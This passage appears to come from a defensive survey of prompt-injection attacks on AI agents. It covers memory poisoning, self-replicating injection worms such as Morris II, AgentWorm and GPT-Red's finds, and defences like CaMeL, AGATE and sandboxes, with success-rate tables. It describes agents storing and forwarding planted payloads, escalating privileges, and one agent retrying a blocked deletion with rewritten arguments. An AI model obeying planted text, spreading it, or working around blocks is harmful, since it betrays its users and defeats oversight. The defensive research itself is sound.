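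| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Short warning in the system prompt | 96.8% / 93.2% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 89.4% / 96.6% |
| Warning refined by an automated search | 0.0% / 2.6% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% |
| Labels marking outside content as untrusted, with a reminder not to save it | 69.6% / 84.0% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% |
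| Short warning and labels | 16.0% / 26.4% | 1.8% / 2.6% | 3.4% / 3.0% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of the last three defences reduced the rate to between 0 and 0.2%. No defence worked well for every model, and the refined warning looked much better before the attack was adapted to it. Under either kind of warning, the models could still save facts when the user directly asked them to, so the warnings did not simply disable memory.

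All of these measures rely on the model to follow instructions. The text can also be checked separately, but how well this works depends on the checker. In Leong's tests, a small language model and a classifier trained on 60 examples both let every false compliance rule through, while three much larger models flagged the same text. None of Leong's six main defences inspected the record as it was being written, which would be a natural point for a check. Wang and colleagues report that paraphrasing the input and filtering out text with improbable wording did not stop MemPoison.

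### Limits on what memory can do

A program can also restrict access to memory that already contains a false record. Leong compared six defences on nine open models that had all stored the attacker's rule, with 360 runs for each. The attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs without a defence, about the same with four kinds of filter, and 77.8% with security rules in the system prompt. Removing the tool that reads stored values reduced the success rate to 11.1% overall and to zero for eight of the nine models.

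That defence removes most of the benefit of memory, and Leong did not measure how much worse agents do on tasks that need memory. It can also fail, because an agent that cannot read the stored rule may search for the original document. In another test, Mistral Large 3 still sent the email to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13.

A narrower measure left the tool in place but deleted any email address from the recalled text that the user had not mentioned in the current message. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero on three models. Leong calls it a proof of concept because an attacker could disguise the address. In the signed lease example, the measure would remove the attacker's archive address, but also a genuine one that the user had saved to avoid typing it each time.

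Each stored record could carry a label, read by the model or preferably by the program around it, showing that a claim came from an outside document. The labels that Pulipaka and colleagues tested mark the document while the model reads it but are not copied into the records it saves. Some models add a caution themselves. Of the 33 records in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept the attacker's address, 18 included a request to verify the rule before using it. GPT-5.6 Sol later sent the attacker far fewer emails than GPT-5.4, whose records contained no such caution, but these are different models, so the caution may not be the reason. To be reliable, a label would have to be copied automatically to every summary or new record based on the original, as CaMeL does for the data it tracks during a task.

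Expiry would delete records after a set time unless the user renews them. Neither Leong nor Pulipaka and colleagues tested it, but MemoryDojo's results give some idea of what it could achieve. In sequences that mixed all four areas, the payload's effect faded on its own in four of the memory systems. With Letta, the agent still acted on the payload in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, so a time limit could help there. However, if the limit were counted from when a record was written, every copy would get a new expiry date, so copies would need to inherit the original's date.

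## Injections that copy themselves from agent to agent

A false memory compromises later sessions of a single agent. An injection can also spread to other agents by making the first agent write a copy of the payload where the others will read it. OpenAI and two academic teams reported self-copying injections in 2026, all in test environments.

### The Viral Agent Loop

*SOK* calls this process a Viral Agent Loop and expresses it as

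Invoke(A, P) —writes→ Δ and Retrieve(B) ∋ Δ ⊇ P

Agent A reads the payload, P, and acts on it by writing Δ, which contains P (written ⊇). Δ is then among the things agent B later retrieves (written ∋) and reads.

In the mailbox example, suppose the building manager's altered message also makes the assistant copy the message into every email it sends. When the user has the assistant answer the colleague, the answer contains the payload, and the colleague's assistant then reads that answer. Here the user's assistant is A, the colleague's assistant is B, and the answer is Δ.

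The formula describes only one step. It is true as soon as B retrieves the text, even if B ignores it, but an outbreak requires B to write a copy that affects a third agent. Ordinary email can also satisfy the formula, since mail programs often quote the previous message in a reply. The formula also misses some cases, because an agent may pass on a paraphrase that works as well as the original.

*SOK* emphasises that the loop does not need a flaw in any program's code. Each agent follows text it has read and uses permissions it legitimately has, so there may be no bug for a software update to fix.

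### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated a self-copying injection on email assistants. They called it Morris II, after the 1988 worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next across the internet. The assistants used retrieval-augmented generation over stored messages, and a malicious email entered one assistant's store. When a search retrieved the email, the model copied its payload into an outgoing message, along with confidential information. The recipient's assistant stored that message, and the cycle could repeat.

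The post *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* on Bruce Schneier's blog reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which covered spam as well as data theft. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, applied the idea to messages between language models in a multi-agent system. In such a system, one agent's output is routinely another's input, so the payload can spread without being retrieved by a search.

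Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentWorm* that Morris II ran in a simplified environment and stops working once the search no longer retrieves the poisoned message. This is a fair criticism of its reach, but the message collection did persist after a session ended. The 2026 attacks mainly improve on Morris II by storing the payload in files that the agent's program loads automatically, whatever the user asks.

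### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. They report more than 40,000 active OpenClaw agents. Many of them take part in group chats, where they read messages from strangers and other agents. OpenClaw also loads AGENTS.md and several similar files at the start of every session, without checking who last changed them.

The payload enters when an agent reads a message in a shared channel, persists when the agent writes it into AGENTS.md, and spreads when the agent's later messages carry it to others. Zhang and colleagues tried delivering it through a web page, a skill from the ClawHub registry, and the text of the message itself. They combined each route with three kinds of harm: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further commands from the attacker's server. They ran 50 trials of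 each combination on each of five models, for a total of 2,250.

A script infected the first agent, and from then on the agents acted without human help. To check for persistence, the researchers searched the second agent's AGENTS.md for the payload. They restarted the agent and looked for traces of the harmful action on the computer. Finally, they sent the agent a routine request in a new channel and checked whether its reply contained the payload.

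| Model | Stored the payload | Ran it after a restart | Passed it on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

On average, 63% of trials passed all three stages within three attempts, and 46% did so on the first attempt. The stage rates are slightly inconsistent. If only an agent that has stored the payload can run it or pass it on, at least 88% of the Minimax trials must have passed all three stages, but the reported figure is 84%.

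The "passed it on" column is more useful than the last one for judging how far the injection can spread. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the harmful command after a restart but still sent the payload to others. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", and an owner who looked only for damage would miss them.

Once the payload was in AGENTS.md, no agent removed it. In all 90 further trials, it was still there after five restarts, and the harmful action ran again in 78 to 90% of restarts, depending on how the payload had entered.

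Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the injection could keep spreading from agent to agent. They ran 90 chains of up to five hops, where each hop is an infected agent passing the injection to a new one. The chains apparently used Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models.

| Route | Success in the main test, all models | Average chain length (at most 5 hops) | Success rate per hop |
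|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Skill | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Message text | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

A payload hosted on a web page or in a skill reaches every new victim with the same wording. When a payload spreads through messages, each agent writes it out again, and the wording becomes vaguer and less authoritative as it travels. However, the host or registry can close the first route by taking down the page or skill, while a payload that spreads through messages has no single source to remove.

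The 82% for skills may be higher than a real attack would achieve. The test script provided skill packages that were already installed, so the figure may not account for whether an agent would choose to install one.

Zhang and colleagues describe AgentWorm as the first self-replicating worm against a "production-scale" agent framework, OpenClaw. "Production-scale" refers to OpenClaw's popularity. The experiment itself was small, with several agents running on one computer and a simulated chat channel. They acknowledge that an injection would probably spread more slowly and fail more often in real channels than in their tests, because real channels are busier and people in them may notice a strange request.

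The attack also worked on Hermes, an agent with separately written code. Hermes scans new skills for suspicious patterns and blocked the original payloads every time. After Zhang and colleagues adapted the payloads, the scanner found nothing, and the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes also loads the full text of a skill only when the agent asks for it, which gave the payload fewer chances to run.

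### Spread between different frameworks

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied whether an injection could move between different agent programs. They tested three open-source frameworks, which they call A, B and C because the developers were still dealing with the flaws. The attack began with one message from an ordinary account and needed no human action afterwards.

| Setting | Stored | Returned to the context | Passed on | Hops |
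|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Framework B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Framework C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Across frameworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The results are given only as pass marks, without the number of trials, so they show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Zha and Wang also report that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old, small models, complied in 100% of cases, but they don't say how many cases there were.

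The attack used a feature of many long-running agents, in which the program wakes the agent at set intervals and shows it a file of pending tasks so that it can work without being asked. A payload in that file returns to the context each time, and the interval largely determines how fast the injection spreads. Zha and Wang found 31 files or records that could carry a payload back to the model. The program puts 26 of these in the user's turn and five in the system prompt. Models followed the payload more often when it was in the user's turn. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat such text as a direct request and give it more weight because it comes near the end of the context. They rate compliance only as "high" and "lower", but the result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that an injection works better when the model takes it for user text.

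An injection that spreads can also give the attacker more authority. In one test, an infected agent that could only write files and send messages passed the payload to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions, another case of the confused deputy. Restricting the agents that read strangers' messages is therefore not enough if more powerful agents trust what the restricted agents write.

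Zha and Wang also used language models to search for payloads that would survive summarising and paraphrasing. They report, without giving figures, that these kept more of their effect than ordinary payloads. If the result holds, defenders can't rely on the weakening that Zhang and colleagues saw in message chains to stop an injection from spreading.

### Ways to break the loop

OpenClaw has built-in controls that an owner can turn on. Zhang and colleagues tested them with four of their five models.

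| Setting | Stored the payload | Ran it after a restart | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Shell commands blocked or restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Tools confined to a sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the shell prevented the harmful commands but hardly affected the spread, because the agent edits its files and sends messages with other tools. The sandbox discarded every change to AGENTS.md at the end of the session, so nothing remained for the next session to load. (It would presumably discard changes the owner wanted as well.)

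Zha and Wang's results suggest a limit to this protection. On Framework A, an agent without permission to write files could not keep the payload but still passed it on. When messaging was disabled instead, the payload persisted but did not spread. A sandbox that only prevents lasting changes may therefore let an agent forward an injection in the session where it reads it. Zhang and colleagues would have missed such cases because they looked for the payload in a later exchange in a new channel.

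Written warnings were less effective. The most specific set, which included a rule against changing workspace files at an outsider's request, lowered the overall attack success rate from 65% to 37%. The agent trusted the files containing the warning and the payload equally, and it often followed the payload because its steps were more concrete.

Few owners seem to use the stronger controls. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, of which none turned on the sandbox and three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to access the agent, but this does not help when the agent reads the payload in a channel it has joined. These figures are only a rough guide to real use, because most of the files were templates or backups and owners who publish their settings may not be typical.

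Zha and Wang propose a more fundamental defence, based on the order of events in an attack:

W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ H(t₃)

W is the writing of attacker-influenced content to a file f, R is a later reading that puts the file into the model's context, H is a high-risk action such as sending a message, and ≺ means "happens before". Each event may be permissible on its own, and only the sequence is dangerous. The proposed system marks a file as tainted when attacker-influenced content enters it, and refuses to load that file while the agent can take high-risk actions. After an outside message that the agent has to read, the system withdraws permission for those actions.

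Zha and Wang prove that no payload can complete the sequence if the system intercepts every reading, keeps every mark and marks everything that a contaminated model writes. The proof is short because these rules forbid steps the payload needs. Applied strictly, the rules would also restrict ordinary work. A mail assistant, which reads strangers' messages all day, could not answer one until some process outside the model had cleared it. Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work, but their evaluation includes no task completion rates.

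### How far an injection can spread

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. With invented figures, suppose that an infected agent's messages reach 10 others, that 20% of those take the message into their context, and that 30% of these pass it on. The average number of new infections is

R = 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6

The first agent infects 0.6 others on average, those infect 0.36, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is

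1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

so the outbreak ends after about 2.5 infections on average. If 60% pass the message on instead of 30%, R is 1.2 and the outbreak can grow. The tenth round would bring about six new infections on average. Growth is still not certain, since all the early copies may fail by chance. If each of the 10 agents becomes infected independently with a probability of 12%, about two-thirds of outbreaks die out even at R = 1.2.

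With these contact figures, R falls below one when the pass-on rate drops below 50%. A defence can therefore end an outbreak without stopping every copy, and when R is slightly above one, a modest improvement in the models can be enough. Changing the other factors can also end an outbreak. If each agent could message only five others, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

This model leaves out a great deal. Real agents do not all have 10 contacts, and one that posts to a large mailing list could start an outbreak that could not be predicted from the average. Contacts also overlap, so later copies increasingly reach agents that are already infected. Agents run on different models, and a payload that works on one may fail on another or become less effective as agents rewrite it. A provider that recognises the payload could also block it for all its customers at once.

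The calculation's largest omission is probably persistence. It assumes that each agent has one round of contacts, but a payload stored in an instruction file can reach new agents in every session. At 0.6 new infections per session, an injection dies out if each agent stays infected for only one session. If each agent stays infected for two sessions and meets different agents each time, it causes 1.2 new infections, and the injection can grow.

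Zhang and colleagues' own projection, which includes persistence, assumes 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. Multiplying five by the overall success rate gives 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infected share of all agents settles at 95 to 97%, depending on the model. If they clean half, it settles at 37 to 58%.

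These projections assume that targets give every message the same attention as in the laboratory. If only 20% of contacts put the message into the target's context, the rates would fall to 0.84 and 0.4 new infections per cycle. At the slower pace of cleaning, an infection would last 20 cycles on average, so even the lower rate could produce eight new infections. At the faster pace, it would last two cycles, and an outbreak among Kimi agents would die out because each infected agent would cause only 0.8 new infections on average. The prediction of near-total infection therefore depends heavily on how often agents read each other's messages and how quickly people find the infected ones, neither of which Zhang and colleagues measured.

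### Self-copying injections found by GPT-Red

OpenAI encountered self-copying injections while training models to resist attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker of the same name, a language model trained against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a real failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. On a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

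On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI had given the attacker the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection in a publicly visible output. The finding therefore shows that an automated search can produce self-copying injections when given that goal, but it does not suggest that ordinary injections become self-copying by accident.

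The two accounts describe these examples, all with simulated tools:

| Channel | Model attacked | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A research model based on GPT-5.4-mini | Answered a message and included the whole original, with the injection |
| Files | A research model based on GPT-5.4-mini | Deleted a folder of reports and copied the injection into a file |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | GPT-5.5 | Followed a series of messages away from the user's task, then sent messages and reposted the injection |

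In the email example, the user had asked for a reply arranging a training session, and the injection's only other effect was to change the reply's language. People often quote messages, so a recipient would have little reason to be suspicious. CBINEWS adds that GPT-5.5, running in Codex, found the Slack attack, so that attack did not require a specially trained attacker.

Cross reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls, and that OpenAI's published examples show a single agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents. In the Viral Agent Loop, OpenAI showed agent A writing a copy, but didn't show agent B reading that copy and writing another. AgentWorm is stronger evidence of spread, but OpenAI's examples are useful because they involve newer models and everyday tasks.

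OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals it gives GPT-Red and expects this to make future models more resistant. That seems likely for similar attacks, but Ye and colleagues' results make it less certain for unfamiliar ones.

### Other AI worms and cases in the wild

The term "AI worm" can also mean a model that copies itself, or the program that runs it, onto other devices. Such a worm has to get into each computer and either find enough computing power to run there or stay connected to a model elsewhere. A self-copying injection moves only text, and it works through agents that their owners have already installed and given permissions. It can therefore affect an owner without adding a new program to the computer, so a malware scanner may find nothing.

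One kind can lead to the other, for example if a payload makes an agent install a program that spreads by itself. The Cline incident involved neither kind, because the agent that the release installed did not install further copies.

None of these teams reports a confirmed self-copying injection in the wild. Zhang and colleagues used isolated networks, and Zha and Wang used only their own accounts and agents. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI has no indication that such an injection has played a part in a real incident or appeared outside its training environments.

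To confirm that an injection spread from one agent to another, an investigator would have to show that the first agent read the payload and wrote it out, and that the second acted on that copy. Finding many copies would not be enough, because a website can repeat a text on all its pages without any agent taking part. The records needed to show both steps will often belong to two different organisations.

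## CaMeL: keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads untrusted text also chooses the next tool call. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind in 2025, assigns these jobs to separate models, so nothing the agent reads during a task can add a step to it. In later tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all injected instructions but made agents fail many ordinary tasks. Separating the models does not stop an attacker who plants false information rather than instructions.

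### How the design works

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program determines which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. The planning model never sees what the tools return.

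A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. The program calls it like any other function, for example to summarise a document or extract a name from an email, and can require its answer to follow a set format, such as an email address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result as a variable with labels that record where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are tags on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities were references that carried permission. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or denies the call.

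Separating the models protects the sequence of steps, a property called control-flow integrity. The policies protect the data by restricting which values can reach which tools.

### One task and two attacks

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in the notes of the last team meeting and send him the project plan. The planner might write this program:

| Step | Value stored | Labels |
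|---|---|---|
| Read the meeting notes | Notes | From a shared file that outsiders can edit |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | Address | From the same shared file |
| Open the project plan | Document | From the user's files; the project team may read it |
| Send the document to the address | None | The policy checks the labels of both values |

An outsider adds a passage to the notes telling AI assistants to send the payroll file to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model would have this passage in its context when it chose its next action. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the passage, and that model's answer can only fill in the address. The program has no step that opens the payroll file, and nothing in the notes can add one, so the file is safe even if the passage completely controls the quarantined model's answer.

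Now suppose the outsider replaces Bob's address in the notes with their own. The quarantined model correctly extracts the false address, the program runs as the planner wrote it, and the outsider receives the project plan. The separation does not help because the user wanted every step in the program.

A policy may still stop this attack. It could block sending the document to anyone outside the project team, but that would also block Bob if he were a new contractor. Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter example, which forbids direct messages to any recipient taken from an untrusted source. That would block this task even when the notes are correct. A looser policy that accepted any company address would allow a false address belonging to another employee. False data therefore gets through whenever it fits both the plan and the policy.

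CaMeL normally checks a policy just before each call, so it may catch a forbidden step only after a long and costly run. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole program before it runs. If some path through the program would break a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and can write another plan. Checking the whole program also allows rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. However, the check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

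### Results on AgentDojo

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests support the claim about attacks but show weaker task performance.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and had another agent, the orchestrator, delegate work to them. They ran 949 attacked tasks per model. They set no policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the models.

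| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | Attack success rate with CaMeL in each agent | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% |

On average, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL may partly reflect limited ability rather than resistance to attacks, since a model that completes few of the user's tasks will probably also fail at many of the attacker's.

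Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for several agents. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This drop may therefore shrink further with models that plan better.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a heavier loss in another test, in which none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, the rival defence that the paper proposes, completed 59. The comparison may understate CaMeL's performance because SecureClaw's designers had to adapt CaMeL to their test.

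Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its task success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Even if few attacks succeed when CaMeL is tested without policies, the results do not show whether it would stop the false address in the meeting notes, or how many tasks it would still complete with the policies needed to stop it.

Developers must also write the policies and describe exactly what each tool returns, because the planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an idea of the effort, though for a different system. That system's rules covered 149 data fields for 24 sensitive operations, and an initial audit found 18 problems, including missing limits on destinations.

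### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

CaMeL can handle a task with unknown details as long as its steps are known in advance. The planner does not need Bob's address to write a program that finds it and sends him a file. The program can also include conditional steps, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if the notes mention a date.

If the user instead asks the assistant to do everything on the to-do list in the notes, the planner cannot write the program without seeing the list, because one item might require a payment and another a change to a document. But showing the list to the planner would let anyone who can edit the notes choose the agent's actions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks like this, where untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions, as a fundamental limitation of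 the approach.

Programming is often like this, because an agent learns what to do next from error messages. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, Claude Code followed an instruction in an error message to run a malicious setup script. Hiding error messages from a planner would have prevented it from following that instruction, but also from following genuine instructions for errors it had not anticipated.

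Fides, a related system, calls the planner again after each step but hides the contents of tool results from it. The planner can then write the program one step at a time, but it still cannot take new instructions from a document.

### Extension to computer use

Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which seem a poor fit because they normally look at the screen before every click. The planner writes a program in advance, with branches for the situations the agent might meet. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call checks for a predicted condition, such as a cookie notice, and the interpreter takes the corresponding branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that did not run.

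The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications. According to the abstract, the system retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without CaMeL, and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt per task, the system completed 31 of the 109 (28%).

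The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models, but this seems to compare three attempts with CaMeL to one without it. On the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, the small model UI-TARS completed 51 on the first attempt with CaMeL, while its published success rate without CaMeL works out to 60 tasks. Extra attempts help a user only if the successful one can be identified and the failed ones do no damage.

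CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent in these tests, while a version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

An attacker can still deceive the vision model with false content on the screen, much like the false address in the meeting notes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The program included a routine step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website. They call this "branch steering" because the attacker chooses among steps the planner has already written.

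Policies are harder to apply here because the same click may close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, which exposed the fake notice in one type of advertisement but not in another. They also tried a second vision model as a checker. It struggled to distinguish fake notices from real ones, did not stop an attack that altered an advertisement's pixels, and raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

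### How untrusted data can become an instruction again

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. Text planted in the database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside email address.

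The database agent and the orchestrator kept the planted text in variables that their planners could not see. But the orchestrator inserted the summary, which contained the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and it accounts for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the table above.

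The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into an instruction and a set of values. The instruction must not depend on any tool result. The values keep their labels, and the receiving planner does not see them. No attack succeeded against this version, but it lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The protection covers only agents that use the same protocol, so it would not control how another company's assistant interprets an ordinary email.

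Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL labels data within a single agent. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. Otherwise the variable stays unmarked, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send that information out. An outsider would probably find this hard to exploit because the planner writes the program. Still, the gap shows that a design can separate the models correctly and leak information through its interpreter. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that rules out such leaks, and attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks.

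*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the initial prompt. If a user copies a stranger's text into the request, that text therefore goes directly to the planner. Greshake and colleagues described such copying as one way to deliver an attack.

### AGATE: checks on an existing agent

CaMeL requires developers to replace the usual agent loop. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that leaves the loop in place and checks tool calls before they run. The system checks separately whether someone with the necessary authority has permitted the call and whether the data in the call may go to its destination.

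Permission can come only from the operator's settings or from an approval recorded by the surrounding program, so a note in a file claiming that the user already agreed to a refund has no effect. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

To trace data, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character fragments of what the agent reads and looks for the same fragments in outgoing calls. In one example, the agent receives work instructions to copy a "deployment check" from a private file into a public internet record. The value is really a server credential. Neither reading the file nor writing the record looks harmful, but a matching fragment links the two.

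The evaluation shows how AGATE behaves but not how many attacks it prevents. The agent made the targeted type of call in all twelve business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record calls, and in two of the twelve on a platform where AGATE could block them. However, only on the first platform did the agent receive an instruction that carried the scenario's content into its context, so the difference cannot be attributed to AGATE.

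One of the two calls on the second platform was legitimate, and the other was a real failure. The agent tried to delete a simulated mailbox based on a forged approval. AGATE blocked that attempt, but the agent rewrote the arguments and its next deletion request went through.

In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE also denied at least one call. Five of the eight denials involved legitimate reuse of text, and two were false matches on a file name. The study did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

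### Outside influence in legitimate work

Some guardrails try to detect attacks by measuring how much outside text influenced an action, for example by removing each source in turn and calculating how much support the proposed action loses. Ahad and colleagues object that legitimate actions also depend on outside text. A user who asks an agent to pay Alice may expect it to look up her account number. The banking tool then influences the payment, but the user still chose the recipient.

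In 24 test cases, the payment or other action stayed the same and only the source of one required value changed. When the value came from a tool instead of the user, the score moved towards "attack" in every case, with both scoring models. This harmless change moved the score further, on average, than changing the action to one the user had not authorised. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging any legitimate actions missed most of the unauthorised ones.

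Ahad and colleagues then tested complete guardrails. AgentWatcher, which uses a model to assess influential passages, reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but also task success from 60% to 28%. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would make the same call if outside text had less control over it. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

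AttriGuard was more useful in live runs, where it reduced the rate of one selected unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. A guardrail can therefore prevent harm even if it is poor at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. These results come from 24 constructed cases and 14 live tasks, so they are evidence of a weakness in the method but can't be used to estimate how often it would disrupt real work.

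CaMeL records where data came from instead of estimating its influence, but a badly chosen policy can cause the same problem. A rule against emailing addresses taken from untrusted sources would block the email to Bob, even though the user asked the assistant to find his address in one. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes SARA, a system that accepts outside data when it fills in a detail of an authorised task and rejects it when it would add a new effect. In the paper's four main tests, attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases. SARA still has to infer what the user meant, and its designers count any wrong approval as a failure of the defence.

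### What the alternatives guarantee

Most other defences make an attack less likely to succeed, while a few rule out particular actions.

| Defence | How it works | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to rank instructions by source | The model learns to give users and developers priority over tool results | Nothing in a particular case | The model follows an unfamiliar attack |
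| Marking untrusted text | The program labels or encodes outside text, or repeats the user's request after it | Nothing; the model may disregard the marks | Persuasive text still affects the model |
| Filters | A classifier or model detects or removes instructions | Nothing for wording the filter misses | False facts contain no instruction to detect |
| A second model as checker | Another model reviews proposed calls | Nothing; the checker can make mistakes | The attacker's text also deceives the checker |
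| Narrow permissions | A program outside the model refuses certain calls | A forbidden call does not run | The agent misuses a permitted call |
| Human approval | A person must accept a call before it runs | No covered call runs without acceptance | The person accepts a harmful call |
| CaMeL | The planner never reads untrusted data | Untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan | False data leads a permitted step to the wrong result |

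The guarantees in the last three rows hold only if the checks cover every route to the action and the software enforcing them works correctly. Blocking an email tool does little if the agent can send the same message from a command line.

Several defences with good published scores have failed against attackers who adapted to them, so Foerster and colleagues consider defences based on recognising patterns fragile. A system that handles important data therefore still needs limited permissions, even if its defences score highly on a fixed set of attacks.

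Narrow permissions are usually the best place to start because they are simple and do not require a new kind of agent. The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports, for example, could have done its job without shell access. Narrow permissions help less when the harmful action uses the same tool as the task, as when a mail assistant sends the right file to the wrong person.

Human approval suits rare actions with serious consequences, such as large payments. If a program asks about every routine step, people may stop reading the requests or turn them off. Users had turned them off in most of the Codex sessions that passed through Liu and colleagues' decoy routers. The request must also show the details that matter. If it asks only whether to send the project plan to Bob, the user would probably accept without noticing the false address.

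### Whether training can solve the problem

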